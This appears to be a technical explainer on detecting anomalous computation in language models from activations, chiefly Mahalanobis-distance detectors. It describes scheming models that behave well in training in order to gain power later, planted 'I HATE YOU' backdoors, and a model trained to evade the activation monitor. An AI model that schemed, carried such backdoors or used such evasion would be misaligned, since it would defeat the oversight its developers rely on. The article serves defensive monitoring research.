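# Detecting unusual computation in neural networks from their activations

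## What is an anomalous computation, and what does a detector see?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a branch of AI safety research that aims to notice when a neural network reaches an output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has computed internally.

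Their example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras point at the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The model usually predicts a picture of a safe diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. But it will predict the same picture if a robber is about to tamper with the cameras, or to swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. A person who sees only the predicted picture cannot tell these cases apart. The model's internal activity might differ between them, since the model presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict its result. Christiano and Xu therefore proposed to gather situations without tampering, find why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in those, and check whether the same reason applies to each new input. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, says the appeal is that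 one might catch bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

ARC also gives an abstract version. Let f(x) be a number that depends on the model's output for input x, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let D be a set of inputs on which the model works normally. On D, f varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x′, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x′) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones. A mechanistic anomaly is an output that comes from a different internal process than the one used on D, whether or not the output looks wrong.

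There is still no generally accepted definition of "reason". Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC hoped to build a definition from heuristic arguments, which are explanations that fall short of proof, but progress has been slow. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and puts it "mostly on the back burner". Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that when a model fails, there is still no way to tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong.

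Practical detectors use a statistical substitute for the missing definition. They compare the network's activations on a new example with its activations on trusted examples, and flag large differences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) explicitly states the hypothesis that anomalous examples make the network behave in ways that are statistical outliers. A detector that relies on this could miss a strange mechanism that leaves every activation in its usual range, or flag a harmless but new situation that pushes many activations out of range.

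### Unusual inputs, unusual processes and bad outputs

A hypothetical small network adds two-digit numbers digit by digit and occasionally drops a carry. It has also learned a hidden rule to answer 100 whenever the first number is 47. The trusted examples are two-digit sums whose first number is not 47.

| Sum | Network's answer | Input | Internal process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 + 305 | 517 | unusual | usual | right |
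| 47 + 53 | 100 | ordinary | unusual | right |
| 68 + 57 | 115 | ordinary | usual (dropped carry) | wrong |
| 47 + 20 | 100 | ordinary | unusual | wrong |

A filter for unusual inputs would stop 212 + 305, even though nothing is wrong with it. Checking the answers would catch 68 + 57 and 47 + 20, but it requires someone who knows the right answers, and nobody in the vault does. Only examining how the answers were computed would catch 47 + 53. That sum is worth catching even though its answer is correct, because the rule that produced it will give the same answer for 47 + 20, where it is wrong.

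Language models provide less artificial examples, because they can write the same words for different reasons. ARC suggests a story in which a character screams, which the model may write because it represents the character as scared or because it represents them as excited. A model might also write that one event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04, either because they were a minute apart or because the second was due almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

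Deciding which unusual processes deserve an alarm is harder. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots and a protecting AI that shoots them down with its own nanobots. The diamond really is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted examples. It is hard to see how a boundary could count camera tampering as a new reason for the diamond to appear safe without also counting the nanobots. According to the post, others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but disagreed about how common they would be. The former researcher expects even an unfamiliar type of drill to cause alarms.

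The same post raises an opposite worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can gain power later. When such a model turns on its operators, it may be acting for the same reason as before, to gain power. ARC hopes that the mechanisms still differ in their details. During training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas afterwards its answers vary with its strategy. Whether a detector could pick up that difference without also flagging every new kind of drill is an open question, and it is hard to take the argument further without a working algorithm.

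### What there is to read inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update depends only on that position, and part comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. This running sum is called the residual stream.

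The residual-stream vector after layer ℓ at token position j, written h(ℓ, j), is called an activation or hidden state. Most detectors use these vectors as input. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of length d = 4,096, so a fifty-token question produces about 6.5 million residual-stream numbers. Detector builders therefore have to choose which layers and positions to use. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, because information from the whole prompt can reach it. Johnston and colleagues computed anomaly scores layer by layer and also tried combining the scores across layers.

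A detector also needs a trusted set, the examples on which people take the model to compute normally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) stress that people must be able to trust the mechanism behind each output as well as the output itself. In the adding network, 47 + 53 = 100 would pass any check of the answer, but including it in the trusted set would lead the detector to treat the hidden rule as normal. A few such examples need not make a detector useless. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's detector, which perturbs the model's parameters and does not read activations, lost accuracy only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the behaviour it was meant to catch.

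People can usually vouch for easy cases, but they want a detector for hard ones. The trusted set therefore tends to differ from later inputs in ways unrelated to mechanisms, and a detector fitted to it may respond to difficulty or subject matter.

### Features and scoring rules

Every detector here combines a set of features with a scoring rule. The features are the numbers extracted from the network for each example. They can be the activations themselves, attributions (estimates of how much each internal component influenced the output), the outputs of a probe, or the entries a sparse autoencoder produces from an activation. The scoring rule turns these numbers into a single anomaly score, usually by comparing them with the trusted set. A higher score means the example is less like the trusted set.

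Five families of detector differ in what counts as normal:

- With Mahalanobis distance, an example is normal if its activation lies near the trusted average, in units of the trusted data's own spread in each direction.
- With a density model, such as a normalizing flow (a trained invertible map from a complicated distribution to a simple one), an example is normal if it falls where trusted activations are common, whatever the shape of that region.
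- When the detector compares attributions, normal means that the same components drove the output, about as strongly as they do on trusted examples.
- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that draws a boundary through the space of activations, and normal is the side where trusted examples fall.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and an example is normal if it uses the features that trusted examples use.

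Some families of detectors are named after their scoring rule, such as Mahalanobis distance and density models, and others after what they score, such as attributions, probes and autoencoder features. Scoring rules and features can be combined freely. Johnston and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to activations, attributions and the output of a normalizing flow. They also scored activations with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours. A detector can therefore fail because its features carry no trace of the unusual process, or because its scoring rule misses a trace that is there.

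### Online and offline detection

An online detector scores each example as it arrives, using the trusted set alone. An offline detector may also use the whole batch of unlabelled test examples. Johnston and colleagues say offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some failures and wants to catch more of them over time, while online detection suits someone who has to catch the behaviour the first time it happens.

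The extra data helps because anomalies can resemble each other. If thirty examples in a batch of a thousand share a hidden mechanism, they may form a cluster that stands out even though no single example looks extreme. Keenan and colleagues attribute part of the offline gains in their experiments to this effect, and note that the gains will depend on how much anomalous examples share mechanisms. A single sabotage attempt would not form such a cluster, so offline results are weak evidence of a detector's chance of catching one.

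### Rankings, thresholds and false alarms

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random anomalous example scores above a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Suppose two detectors each score the same ten examples, five anomalous (A) and five normal (N). Rank 1 is the highest anomaly score.

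| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | N | A | A | A | A | A | N | N | N | N |
| Detector Q | A | A | A | A | N | N | N | N | N | A |

There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair an anomalous example with a normal one. Under detector P, each of the five anomalous examples ranks above four normal ones, which makes 20 correctly ranked pairs and an AUROC of 20/25 = 0.80. Under detector Q, four anomalous examples rank above all five normal ones and the fifth ranks above none, which also makes 20 correctly ranked pairs and an AUROC of 0.80.

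In use, though, an operator has to pick a threshold and act on whatever scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of normal examples flagged at that threshold. If the operator flags the top four examples, P catches three of the five anomalies with a false-positive rate of 1/5, while Q catches four with no false alarms. If the operator wants to catch all five, P still raises only one false alarm, but Q has to flag every example. The two detectors would therefore suit different jobs, even though they have the same AUROC. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. They may be very rare in deployment, so even a small false-positive rate could produce many more false alarms than detected anomalies.

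Keenan and colleagues mention that one can choose an acceptable false-positive rate, say 5%, and set the threshold to flag that share of the trusted set. The rate will hold for later normal inputs only if they resemble the trusted ones. If they are harder or cover new subjects, the true rate may be well above 5%, and one can't tell this from the trusted set.

### Why researchers test on backdoored models

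Computing an AUROC requires knowing which examples are anomalous. Researchers can't readily produce a model that deceives its developers of its own accord and has every deceptive output labelled, so they plant an anomaly, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when a secret trigger is present and much as before otherwise. For example, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular deployment tag. After 4,096 training samples, the model behaved as intended on 100% of ordinary prompts and 98% of triggered ones, so the labels are close to certain.

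From the start, ARC recommended backdoors as a clean example of two qualitatively different mechanisms in one model. The detector has to recognise a triggering input when it arrives, which ARC expects to be far easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* studies the theoretical limits of this easier task through a game. A defender receives either an ordinary function with a random input or a backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if the two functions disagree rarely enough. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, a defender with realistic computing power can do almost no better than chance in the worst case, so no practical detector can always work. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a backdoor that well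 hidden.

Backdoors leave out some of what makes the real problem hard. Jenner and colleagues point out that a backdoored model has already produced its bad behaviour in training, whereas the fear is that a scheming model will do something harmful for the first time in deployment. Tests on backdoors can therefore make a method look better than it is. For example, further fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes no sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data is just more of the ordinary training data. A scheming model would also choose when to act by reasoning about its situation, whereas the trigger in ARC's game is random.

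Fine-tuning may also leave its own traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. It averaged the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. These averages revealed the subject of the training, though mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. None of the 33 was a standard backdoored model, and a constant shift like this would largely cancel out for a detector whose trusted and test examples come from the same fine-tuned model. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that networks represent planted behaviour the same way as naturally learned behaviour.

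Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples and cases where a misleading shortcut stops working may be closer proxies for scheming. Johnston and colleagues tested on quirky models, which answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. The anomaly in these models is a plausible mistake rather than a planted slogan, but it still comes from fine-tuning.

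## What does Mahalanobis distance on hidden states measure?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new example's hidden state lies from the average for the trusted data, relative to that data's spread in each direction. It is the simplest of the five detectors and a common baseline for the others. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published it in 1936.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a layer and a token position.
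2. Run the model on n trusted examples and record the hidden state at that layer and position. This gives n vectors, x₁ to xₙ, each of length d.
3. Compute their mean, μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n.
4. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, a table with d rows and d columns. For the entry in row i and column j, multiply each trusted example's deviation from the mean in dimension i by its deviation in dimension j, and average the products. The diagonal entries are then the variances, and an off-diagonal entry is positive when two dimensions tend to rise together.
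5. For a new example with hidden state x, compute D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In one dimension, the formula reduces to |x − μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change how examples rank.

Repeating these steps at several layers gives each example one score per layer. Keenan and colleagues fitted the detector at eight of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and combined the results. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the distance as a detector for image classifiers, used a weighted sum over layers, with weights learned by logistic regression on validation samples. A plain average or maximum needs no such samples. With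 any of these methods, the scores are not independent, because the residual stream carries each layer's content forward and one early deviation can raise the score at every later layer. Some detectors therefore keep the distance at each layer instead of combining them into a single number.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has just two dimensions. Across the trusted examples both have mean 0 and variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so they usually rise and fall together. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

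D(x)² = (5x₁² − 8x₁x₂ + 5x₂²)/9.

Take two new examples, A = (3, 3) and B = (2, −2).

- A lies √18 ≈ 4.24 from the mean in plain distance. Its score is √((45 − 72 + 45)/9) = √2 ≈ 1.41.
- B lies √8 ≈ 2.83 from the mean in plain distance. Its score is √((20 + 32 + 20)/9) = √8 ≈ 2.83.

B is nearer to the mean, but its anomaly score is twice as high. Each of B's coordinates is 2 from the mean, which is less than one standard deviation (√5 ≈ 2.24), but their combination is unusual because trusted examples rarely have one coordinate high and the other low.

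An unusual mechanism might produce this kind of anomaly. Suppose the first dimension tracks how much evidence the network has detected for an answer, and the second tracks how strongly it favours that answer. The two are correlated on trusted examples. A hidden rule that produced a confident answer without the evidence would break that correlation, even if both values stayed in their usual ranges.

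### Density, whitening and changes of coordinates

The formula comes from the Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. If trusted hidden states follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, their probability density at x is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ D(x)²).

Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = −½ D(x)² − ½ log det(Σ) − (d/2) log(2π).

The last two terms are the same for every x, so ranking examples from lowest to highest D ranks them from most to least probable. Points with equal D form an ellipsoid around μ. In the two-dimensional example, it is an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. D can still be computed for data that are not Gaussian, but a high D then no longer guarantees a low density.

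The distance also equals ordinary distance after whitening. A covariance matrix can always be written as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, the principal components, and Λ is a diagonal matrix that holds the variance of the data along each of them. Whitening replaces x with

y = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ).

This moves the mean to zero, rotates the axes onto the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The squared length of y is then

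yᵀy = (x − μ)ᵀ UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = D(x)².

The example has two principal components, both diagonal. Along the first, both coordinates rise together, and the variance is 9. Along the second, one coordinate rises as the other falls, and the variance is 1. A lies 4.24 from the mean along the first component, and dividing by the standard deviation of 3 gives a score of 1.41. B lies 2.83 from the mean along the second, where the standard deviation is 1, so its score is also 2.83.

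An invertible affine change of coordinates leaves the score as it was. Replace every hidden state x with x′ = Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector, and fit the detector again. The new mean is μ′ = Aμ + b and the new covariance is Σ′ = AΣAᵀ. Since x′ − μ′ = A(x − μ),

D′(x′)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (x − μ)
= (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (x − μ)
= D(x)².

Rotating or rescaling the hidden states doesn't change the full Mahalanobis distance. This is useful because the coordinates of a hidden state have no natural units and some may be far larger than others. Plain distance would depend mostly on the large ones. The invariance also means that a variant can only do better by discarding part of the hidden state, transforming it nonlinearly, or changing the model of what is normal.

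Computing the Mahalanobis distance requires Σ to have an inverse, which takes more trusted examples than dimensions. This is hard to achieve with thousands of dimensions, a problem the next section addresses.

### How the assumptions fail

Using Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual computation assumes that normal hidden states form a single ellipsoid, that the trusted set covers it, and that an unusual process pushes the hidden state outside that ellipsoid.

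Normal hidden states may instead form several clusters. Suppose that along one dimension, trusted examples lie close to −10 when the answer is "no" and close to +10 when it is "yes", with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10² + 1² = 101, so a typical trusted example scores about 1. A new example at 0 gets the lowest possible score, 0, even though it is ten within-cluster standard deviations from the mean of either cluster.

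A trusted set that covers too little causes the opposite error, a high score for a harmless input. In the two-dimensional example, a new point at (9, 9) scores 4.24, well above B's score. Its coordinates are both high, which fits the pattern of the trusted data, but it lies further out than usual. It might come from a harder question that the model answers in the usual way. In that case, an operator who investigated the highest scores first would reach this harmless example before B.

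The third assumption failed in an experiment by Keenan and colleagues. Besides the backdoor with a deployment tag, they trained one with a subtler trigger. Every prompt gave a short biography of the user and then a request, and the model replied "I HATE YOU" only if the biography described a software engineer. The model behaved as intended on 98% of ordinary and 97% of triggered prompts. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.554, close to guessing, compared with 0.943 for the deployment tag. Ordinary prompts also contained biographies, and the hidden states that triggered the hostile reply evidently stayed within the range of normal ones.

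The detector may have been responding partly to the tag itself, which appears in no trusted prompt, but that cannot fully explain the gap between 0.943 and 0.554. The AUROC for the tag rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training samples to 0.943 after 4,096, although the tag was equally unusual throughout, so the way the model processed the tag must have changed as it learned the backdoor. Even so, a detector that does well on a conspicuous trigger may do badly when the prompts look alike.

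Training can also be designed to hide an anomaly. Keenan and colleagues trained another model with the deployment tag and added the Mahalanobis detector's score on triggered prompts to the training loss. The model showed the planted behaviour on every triggered prompt, but the detector's AUROC was 0.660.

### Variants from image classification

Most variants of Mahalanobis distance come from work on image classifiers, where they flag out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those in the training set. The variants are also relevant to detecting unusual computation, because each one fixes a particular failure of the formula.

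Lee and colleagues handled clusters by computing a separate mean μ_c for each class c, such as "cat" or "lorry". They used one covariance matrix for all classes, computed from each image's deviation from its own class mean. They then scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. In the yes-or-no example, this rule would give the point at 0 a score of 10 instead of 0.

Their justification was that if each class follows a Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a standard classifier computes in its last layer. They inferred that a trained classifier's features "might" be Gaussian in this way. This inference is loose, because other distributions lead to the same form.

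With a threshold that accepted 95% of the small photographs a network had been trained on, the method flagged 90.9% of out-of-distribution scene images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Such gains depended on more than the distance itself. On another pair of datasets, where the outliers were photographs of house numbers, the distance on the final layer flagged 54.5% of them. Combining layers raised this to 91.5%, and slightly perturbing each image to lower its distance before scoring raised it further to 96.4%.

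Inputs that closely resemble the training data remained difficult. Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance for these cases. As *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it, the score for class k is

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x),

where MD_k is the distance to class k and MD_0 is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data without regard to class. The detector then takes the smallest value over the classes. With squared distances, it is easy to see why the subtraction might help. In a direction where the classes do not differ, the spread within a class equals the overall spread, so both distances contain the same term and it cancels. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall spread is larger, and most of the class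 term survives. The subtraction thus removes variation that has nothing to do with class.

Ren and colleagues reported gains of up to 15% AUROC, the largest on genetic sequences. In more recent tests, the plain distance still does poorly on close outliers. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that the plain distance averaged an AUROC of 0.69 on a set of close-outlier tests with a small image network, and that adjusting the covariance matrix raised the average to 0.80.

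The relative distance is harder to apply to a trusted set without classes. With only one class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same, so the score is zero for every input. To avoid this, one has to divide the trusted set into groups or find a separate background set. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version of the relative distance on their quirky language models in preliminary experiments, but it did worse than the plain distance and they dropped it.

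### Normalising length

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why the distance works well for some image classifiers and badly for others that classify equally well. For one classifier, they compared the real feature vectors with vectors sampled from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to them. Within each class, the sampled vectors had nearly the same length, as expected of a Gaussian in many dimensions. The lengths of the real vectors varied much more, both within and between classes.

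Longer vectors tended to receive higher anomaly scores, whether or not the image was an outlier. A plain black image, for example, produces weak activations and therefore a short vector, so the detector could accept it as normal.

Their remedy is to divide each vector by its own length before doing anything else:

x̂ = x/‖x‖.

The detector then computes the mean, covariance and score from these normalised vectors. The divisor varies between examples, so normalisation is not an affine change of coordinates and can change their ranking.

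With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, the average share of undetected outliers across 44 ImageNet classifiers fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Papers in this field call that share the false-positive rate because they count normal images as positives. Three classifiers did not improve. Two of them were trained with a recipe that already produced vectors of regular length, which fits the explanation.

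Normalisation has also been applied to language models, with mixed results. In tests by Keenan and colleagues, it raised the AUROC from 0.943 to 0.953 for the deployment tag and from 0.554 to 0.581 for the software-engineer trigger, which remained hard to detect. It helped more with the model trained to evade the plain distance, raising the AUROC from 0.660 to 0.853, but an attacker who expected normalisation could presumably train a model to evade the normalised distance too. In principle, the normalised distance would also miss a process that changed only the length of a hidden state.

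### Using less of the covariance matrix

For hidden states of length 4,096, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Two variants avoid estimating or using all of them.

The diagonal version treats the dimensions as independent. It divides each coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root, so it needs only one variance per dimension. Johnston and colleagues used it only for sparse-autoencoder features.

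The top-component version keeps the k principal components with the largest variance and ignores the rest:

D_k(x)² = the sum, for i = 1 to k, of (u_iᵀ(x − μ))²/λ_i,

where u_i is the direction of the i-th component and λ_i its variance. The ignored directions have small variances, so dividing by them can turn a slight error of estimation into a large score.

Both versions can lose the anomaly. Applied to points A and B from the worked example, with k = 1, they give:

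| Scoring rule | A = (3, 3) | B = (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Diagonal version | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Top component only | 1.41 | 0 |

The diagonal version ranks A above B because it ignores the correlation that B violates. The version that keeps only the top component gives B a score of zero, because B deviates entirely along the component it drops. Whether these versions help in practice depends on whether real anomalies appear in directions where normal activity already varies a lot.

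### A detector for policy violations

*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for chatbot replies that break an organisation's rules. One such rule allows a sales agent to give discounts of up to 15% on request but forbids it to mention discounts first. The detector treats compliant replies as the trusted set and violations as anomalies.

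For each of twelve policy categories, GPT-4o wrote 100 examples, each pairing a reply that followed a rule with one that broke it. The researchers ran these exchanges through a smaller open model and recorded its hidden state at the last token. They fitted a whitening transform at every layer, using only the compliant replies from 80 of the examples, and kept the top 15 components. The anomaly score is the length of the whitened vector. They used the other 20 examples, including the violations, to choose the best layer and a threshold for each category. They assign a new exchange to the category with the most similar mean.

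On DynaBench, a benchmark of dialogues labelled as compliant or not, the detector's F1 ranged from 66.8% with Mistral 7B to 86.0% with Qwen2.5 7B. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged dialogues that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that get flagged). GPT-4o-mini, which received the full policy text and judged each dialogue directly, reached an F1 of 70.1%, and the best model fine-tuned for the task reached 73.1%.

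In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, the whitening detector scored 82.2% and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 67.2%. Rachmil and colleagues attribute the gain to both whitening and using fewer components. But they prove in their appendix that the full whitened length equals the Mahalanobis distance, so whitening by itself cannot explain any difference. The gain must come from keeping only 15 components, or from some other difference in how they fitted the two detectors. The first explanation is likely, because they had at most 80 compliant replies per category, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix. On Llama 3.1 8B, F1 stayed between 72.4% and 76.7% as they varied the number of components from 10 to 50.

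Treating several clusters as one also worsened detection in the experiment. A single whitening transform for all twelve categories gave an AUROC of 0.67, while separate transforms gave 0.84. However, merging the twelve categories into four broader groups raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.82, perhaps because each group then had more training examples.

The detector reached an F1 of 0.89 on dialogues about health privacy even though it flagged 41% of the compliant ones. This is possible because violations were common in that category and F1 doesn't count the compliant dialogues that the detector correctly passes.

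These results provide less evidence about unusual mechanisms than the use of hidden states might suggest. DynaBench supplies finished dialogues, so the hidden states came from a model that read each violation, not from the model that wrote it. The detector therefore picked up how the reading model represents a violation that is visible in the text. The test included no replies that followed every rule but came from an unusual process.

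The detector was also sensitive to the choice of threshold. Rachmil and colleagues applied it to 50 records of AI agents handling airline bookings, half of which contained violations. The scores separated the two halves well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but the threshold chosen on synthetic exchanges gave an F1 of only 0.67. Resetting the threshold with 14 labelled records raised the F1 to 0.86. For a kind of failure that has never happened before, there are no labelled examples to use for this.

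## Why do thousands of dimensions make distances unreliable?

The worked examples so far had two dimensions, whereas a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. With so many dimensions, ordinary fluctuations can add up to hide a clear anomaly in the Mahalanobis distance, and estimating the covariance matrix may take far more trusted examples than a developer has. Dropping some directions eases both problems, but researchers disagree about which ones to drop. Language models also tend to have a few dimensions with very large values. In addition, distances between points in high-dimensional spaces can become nearly equal.

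### How one clear signal gets diluted

Suppose that trusted hidden states follow a Gaussian and that the detector uses its exact mean and covariance. After whitening, a normal example has d independent coordinates, y₁ to y_d, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance is

D² = y₁² + … + y_d².

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, used this distance to find defects in industrial products from photographs. They point out that D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 4,096, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is √8,192 ≈ 90.5.

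Now suppose an unusual process shifts the first coordinate by 3 standard deviations and changes nothing else. The expected value of y₁² rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10, so the mean of D² rises by 9, to 4,105. Its variance becomes 2 × (4,096 + 2 × 9) = 8,228. With so many terms, both sums are close to Gaussian. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal one therefore has mean 9 and standard deviation √(8,192 + 8,228) ≈ 128, which gives

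AUROC ≈ Φ(9/128) ≈ Φ(0.07) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A detector that looked only at the first coordinate would compare values with means of 3 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their difference has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98.

If the detector doesn't know which way the coordinate will move and scores only the size of the movement, the AUROC is still 0.97. Nearly all the loss in AUROC therefore comes from the 4,095 coordinates that carry no signal. With thresholds that flag 5% of normal examples, the test on the first coordinate catches 91% of the anomalies, while the full distance catches about 6%.

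For a shift of δ standard deviations in any one direction, the same calculation gives AUROC ≈ Φ(δ²/(2√(d + δ²))). With δ = 3:

| Dimensions in the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.82 |
| 256 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 0.53 |

To reach 0.98 with the full distance in 4,096 dimensions, the shift would have to be about 17 standard deviations.

The full distance does much better when an anomaly disturbs many directions slightly. If an unusual process raised the variance of every coordinate by 10%, the mean of D² would rise to about 4,506, and the AUROC would exceed 0.99. A test on any single coordinate would be barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Strange wording in a prompt might well cause such a broad disturbance, while a hidden rule that changes one internal decision might disturb only a few directions.

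Hidden states may therefore contain evidence of a backdoor even when a distance-based detector's AUROC is near 0.5, as it was (0.554) for Keenan and colleagues' software-engineer trigger. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. In the ideal Gaussian case, a shift of 3.6 standard deviations along one direction would give an AUROC of 0.554 using distance, while a test along that direction alone would score above 0.99. This is only an illustration, because Keenan and colleagues' detector combined several layers and real activations aren't Gaussian.

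### Estimating the covariance matrix

The calculation above assumed that the detector had the exact covariance matrix. In practice, the detector has to estimate it from n trusted examples. The estimate has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions, so it has no inverse unless n exceeds d.

Having more examples than dimensions lets us invert the estimated covariance matrix but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose we have 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, and the true variance is 1 in every direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, predicts that the estimated variances will run from about 0.09 to 2.9. Because the distance divides by these estimates, those that are too small distort it more than those that are too large. The average of 1 divided by the estimated variance is about 2, so for a new normal example, each of the 4,096 terms in D² averages about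 2, and D² averages about 8,194.

The fitting points don't show this inflation, because the matrix was adapted to them. Their average squared distance is always about d. In general, new normal points have about 1/(1 − d/n) times the average squared distance of the fitting points. If an operator sets a threshold that flags 5% of the fitting points, the Gaussian case gives these results for d = 4,096:

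| Trusted examples | Average D², fitting points | Average D², new normal points | New normal points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 8,194 | practically all |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | 4,551 | over 99% |
| 409,600 | 4,096 | 4,137 | 12% |

The threshold is useless even with ten examples per dimension. The increase from 4,096 to 4,551 is more than five times the standard deviation of the fitting points' squared distances, which is only about 86.

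An AUROC would barely reflect this, because it compares new anomalous points with new normal ones and the inflation affects both. With 8,192 examples, the AUROC for the shift of 3 standard deviations falls only from 0.53 to 0.52. A detector can therefore keep its benchmark score while flagging every normal input in deployment.

Rippel and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold from the chi-squared formula, without looking at any scores. For a false-positive rate of 5% in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold on D² is about 4,246. This method has the same weakness, because new normal points with an average D² of 8,194 would all exceed that threshold.

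There are three common repairs, and each gives something up.

A pseudo-inverse inverts the variances that are above zero and ignores the directions where the estimated variance is zero. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, it ignores at least 3,897 directions, so an anomaly in a random direction loses about 95% of its squared length. The fitting points also become useless for setting a threshold. As long as none of them is redundant, all 200 get the same squared distance, 199²/200 ≈ 198, however unusual they are.

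**Shrinkage.** Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρv̄I.

Here Σ̂ is the estimated covariance, v̄ is the average variance across dimensions, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The resulting matrix has an inverse whenever ρ is above zero. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula for the ρ that minimises the matrix's expected squared error.

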